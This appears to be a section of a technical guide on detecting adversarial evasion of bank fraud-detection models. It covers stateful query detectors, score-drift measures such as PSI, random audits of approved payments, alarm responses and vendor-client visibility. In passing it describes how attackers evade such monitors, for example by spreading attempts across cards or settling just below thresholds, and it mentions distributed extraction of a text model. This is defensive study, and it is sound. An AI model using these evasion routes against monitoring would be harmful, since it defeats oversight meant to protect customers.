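### What newer detectors look for

Recent work checks more than the similarity between queries. *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) looks for patterns in how an attacker updates one query to make the next. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a check on the model's scores. Similar images can be innocent, such as successive stills from a security camera. The scores for those stills should vary without a trend, whereas an attacker who is making progress pushes the scores in one direction. The system therefore collects at least 15 similar queries and tests whether each score depends on the ones before it.

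The next table gives average results on ImageNet photographs mixed with camera stills.

| Detector | Attack queries detected | Reported false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Similarity plus score trend | 100% | 6% |

The false positive rates are hard to interpret because the paper defines them in two ways. They may be the share of ordinary queries that the detector flagged, or the share of flagged queries that were ordinary. Under either definition, checking the scores removed most of the false alarms without missing more attacks.

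*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines a harder problem, in which many seemingly unrelated accounts work together to copy a model that answers text prompts. It reports that monitoring catches simple versions of this attack but can't be relied on to stop every version. A customer who benchmarks the model from ten accounts looks much like a group copying it. Of the 184 predictions recorded before the experiments, 74 were wrong, so intuition seems a poor guide to what this kind of monitoring will catch.

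### Why payments are a harder case

No published study appears to have tested stateful detection on payment data. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only 19 of the 53 attack studies they reviewed tested any defence, and none of the defences they describe monitors a sequence of queries. They excluded papers mainly about defences, so they may have missed some defences. None of the four defence set-ups in *FraudBench* monitors queries either.

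The nearest evidence comes from malware detection. In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) represented each program as a list of yes-or-no features, which resembles a payment record more than an image does. They tested three earlier kinds of stateful detector, including the one by Chen and colleagues. Attackers who saw only the predicted class still evaded them more than 60% of the time in most cases, usually with 100 or fewer queries. Similarity between queries was a weaker clue because attackers can switch whole features on or off instead of making many tiny changes.

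Rashid and Such's own system combines several signals, such as the distance to earlier queries and how unusual the query is compared with the training data. It held evasion to about 20% or less. It relied most on the unusualness signal, which is discouraging for banks because many fraudsters choose amounts and times that look ordinary. Checking a history of 10,000 queries took up to 0.6 seconds, and the time grew in proportion to the length of the history, so a large bank would need a much faster search.

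Genuine payments also repeat far more than photographs do. A commuter may buy the same €2.80 ticket twice a day, or 50 near-identical payments in 25 days. Thousands of people pay the same streaming service €9.99 on the first of the month. A detector that compared payments across all customers would constantly flag these genuine payments unless it allowed for such habits.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove a limit that shows why this matters. With two features and an encoding that preserves distances, it becomes

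detection rate ≤ 1 − exp(−½ × (M / (β × (1 − α)))²)

M is the average distance between genuine queries, β is the typical size of the attacker's random change to each feature, and α is the chance that two genuine queries count as too similar. If the bank allows α = 0.1% and M is three times β, the detector can catch at most about 99% of the attacker's variations. If M equals β, the limit falls to 39%, because it is harder to set a threshold that separates genuine payments from an attack when those payments are closer together.

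The score-trend check might not distinguish attackers from honest customers. When a customer starts paying a new landlord, for example, each transfer makes the recipient more familiar, so the fraud score may fall steadily.

Attackers can also spread their attempts across many cards. If a fraudster uses 300 cards once each, a detector that keeps a separate history for each card never has two attempts to compare. The bank would have to group payments by something the cards share, such as the device or the receiving account, as it does for per-identity limits. Even then, the detector would miss attacks prepared on a substitute model.

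A more promising pattern to monitor in payments is a refusal followed by a slightly different attempt involving the same recipient or device. Honest customers do this too, for example by trying €250 after the bank refuses €500, so a bank would have to measure how often they do it before setting an alarm. It may be better to start by monitoring the scoring API, because someone with stolen credentials can send long runs of similar requests there.

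### Measuring a change in the scores

The second kind of monitoring ignores how an attacker searches and looks for the results. A common summary is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current distribution of scores with a baseline:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

The bank divides the scores into bins. For each bin i, eᵢ is the share of payments expected in that bin from the baseline, and aᵢ is the current share. In this invented example, the bank declines every payment in the top bin.

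| Score bin | Baseline | This week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 50% | 0.067 |
| Medium | 20% | 28% | 0.027 |
| High | 8% | 15% | 0.044 |
| Declined | 2% | 7% | 0.063 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.201 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher means large change. A value of 0.201 is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't identify the cause, which could be an attack, a holiday sale, a new model version or a broken data feed that fills one feature with zeros.

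### How a small attack disappears in the total

Suppose the same bank normally handles 100,000 payments a week, including 100 frauds, and catches 90 of the frauds. A group then lowers the scores of 50 frauds that the bank would have declined, so that they fall just below the threshold. The share of payments in the high bin rises from 8% to 8.05%, and the share declined falls from 2% to 1.95%.

The PSI for that week is about 0.000016, which is below the average of about 0.00003 that random variation alone produces with four bins and 100,000 payments. The index therefore gives no usable sign of the attack, although the detector's recall has fallen from 90% to 40%.

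Narrower measures can work better. The next table assumes that all 50 frauds are transfers to new recipients and that a second model, which the bank runs without acting on its outputs, flags 30 of them. The last column shows each change divided by the standard deviation expected if payments varied independently.

| Weekly count | Normal | With the attack | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
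| All approved payments | 98,000 | 98,050 | 1.1 |
| Approved payments that the second model flags | 300 | 330 | 1.7 |
| Payments just below the threshold | 400 | 450 | 2.5 |
| Approved transfers to new recipients, out of 1,000 | 920 | 970 | 5.8 |
| Transfers to new recipients just below the threshold | 40 | 90 | 7.9 |

The attack stands out only in the right group of customers or payments, and the bank doesn't know that group in advance, so it has to watch many. If it watches 200 groups and investigates every rise of 2.5 standard deviations, chance will produce about one false alarm a week. With a limit of four standard deviations, that falls to about one every three years, and the attack in the example would still trigger an alarm. Real payments vary more than this calculation assumes, because of paydays and holidays, so a bank should set its limits using data from past weeks.

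Scores just below the threshold are worth watching because fraudsters who probe a detector tend to settle there, as Amazon's FraudFox team observed. But this will not catch an attacker who can push scores further down. Comparing the model's scores with those of a second model helps only if the two miss different kinds of fraud, but the bank can investigate disagreements without inconveniencing customers.

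The most direct measure is the number of approved payments later found to be fraudulent. In the example, it rises from 10 a week to 60. Because complaints take time to arrive, the bank should compare each week's payments after the same amount of time has passed. If customers report 30% of missed frauds within two weeks, the bank will know of about 18 cases from the attack week by then, compared with three from a normal week. Comparing the latest week with one from six months ago would hide the increase, because nearly all the complaints about the older week have already arrived.

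### Random audits of approved payments

A bank can't find evasion by investigating only flagged payments, because the detector doesn't flag the payments that evade it. In the example, investigators would find 40 frauds among the flagged payments instead of 90, and a manager might wrongly conclude that fraud had fallen.

Customer complaints reveal only some of the missed fraud. The bank can find more of it by choosing approved payments at random and investigating them. If a type of fraud makes up a share p of approved payments, the number of audits needed for a chance c of finding at least one case is

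n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For a fraud type present in 1 in 1,000 approved payments, a 95% chance takes 2,995 audits.

| Share of approved payments | Share of cases the auditor recognises | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 95% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70% | 990 | 4,279 | 6,577 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

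At five minutes each, 2,995 audits would take about 250 hours. They would find three cases on average, enough to show that the problem exists but too few to estimate its rate well. Estimating it to within about 20% would take nearly 100,000 audits.

The bank can save most of this work by auditing suspicious groups more heavily. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50 evasive frauds, it would need about 5,900 audits spread over all approved payments, but about 57 if it audited only approved transfers to new recipients. It should still audit some payments from every group, because the next attack may use one that nobody is watching. When it estimates total fraud, it has to correct for the uneven sampling. For example, if it audits one payment in ten in a group, each fraud it finds there represents about ten.

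An auditor who looks only at the fields the model used may make the same mistake as the model. Evidence from outside the original record, such as a call to the customer or later complaints about the receiving account, is better. These checks also produce well-supported "genuine" labels, which the bank can add to the trusted test set it uses before releasing a new model.

### Responding to an alarm

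Most alarms will have an innocent cause, so the first response should be cheap and easy to reverse.

| Response | Where it helps | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Step-up check, such as confirming in the bank's app | Stolen cards and passwords | Some customers give up |
| Temporary hold | Scams and hijacked accounts, where the owner may need time to notice | Urgent payments arrive late |
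| Lower threshold | Frauds that score just below the current one | The bank declines more honest payments |
| Rollback to an earlier model | Problems that began with a new version | The bank loses what the new version learned |

In the running example, suppose the bank adds a step-up check for transfers to new recipients. Around 920 customers a week have to complete it. If 3% give up, the bank loses about 28 payments, which at an invented cost of €20 each comes to €560. If the alarm is real, the 50 frauds are worth €500 each and the check stops 80% of them, it saves €20,000. The check is therefore worth adding even if the alarm has only a 3% chance of being real.

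Lowering the threshold for everyone would stop all 50 frauds, worth €25,000, but would also decline the 400 payments that normally score just below it. At €20 each, those declines would cost €8,000, so the bank would need to be about 32% sure that the frauds were real to break even. Lowering the threshold only for transfers to new recipients would decline just 40 of the usual payments, at a cost of €800.

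A step-up check does little against a scammer who has persuaded the account's owner to pay, because the owner will confirm the payment. A hold gives the owner time to reconsider and the bank time to examine the receiving account. Before rolling back to an earlier model, the bank can run that model on the suspicious payments, since the rollback won't help if the earlier model accepts them too.

The bank's response can also reveal that it has noticed suspicious queries. Chen and colleagues suggest closing an account after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which one raised the alarm. When Rashid and Such's system detects an attack, it returns the usual "malware" answer. A bank could likewise use its ordinary decline message, provided that honest customers can still get their payments reviewed.

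### Who can see the signs when a vendor runs the model

When a vendor runs the model, neither the vendor nor its client has all the information needed to spot an attack.

| Signal or action | Bank or merchant | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Queries sent by other clients | Not visible | Visible |
| Scores on the client's payments | Visible if the service returns them | Visible |
| The final decision on each payment | Visible | Visible if the vendor processes payments or the client reports it |
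| Complaints and investigators' findings | Mostly visible | Visible if the client or card network passes them on |
| Changes to the model | Visible if the vendor announces them | Visible |
| Random audits of approved payments | Can contact the customer | Usually needs the client's help |
| Rollback | Depends on the service | Can do it |

If a fraudster makes one attempt at each of 300 shops, a vendor that serves all of them can compare 300 odd payments, while each shop has only one. But the vendor may not learn which payments were fraudulent until the shops report them.

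Score monitoring can also mislead a client that doesn't know when the model has changed. A new version may shift the scores and set off a PSI alarm without any change in the payments. Conversely, if a service recalibrates its scores, as Google's does, a stable score distribution gives merchants less assurance that the underlying model is working as before.

A client can reduce these problems by asking the vendor to attach a model version number to every score and to give notice of major changes. It can also agree with the vendor in advance on whom to contact about an alarm, and on whether the vendor will warn it when other clients are attacked. As an independent check, the client can run a simple second model on its own records, without the vendor's score as an input.
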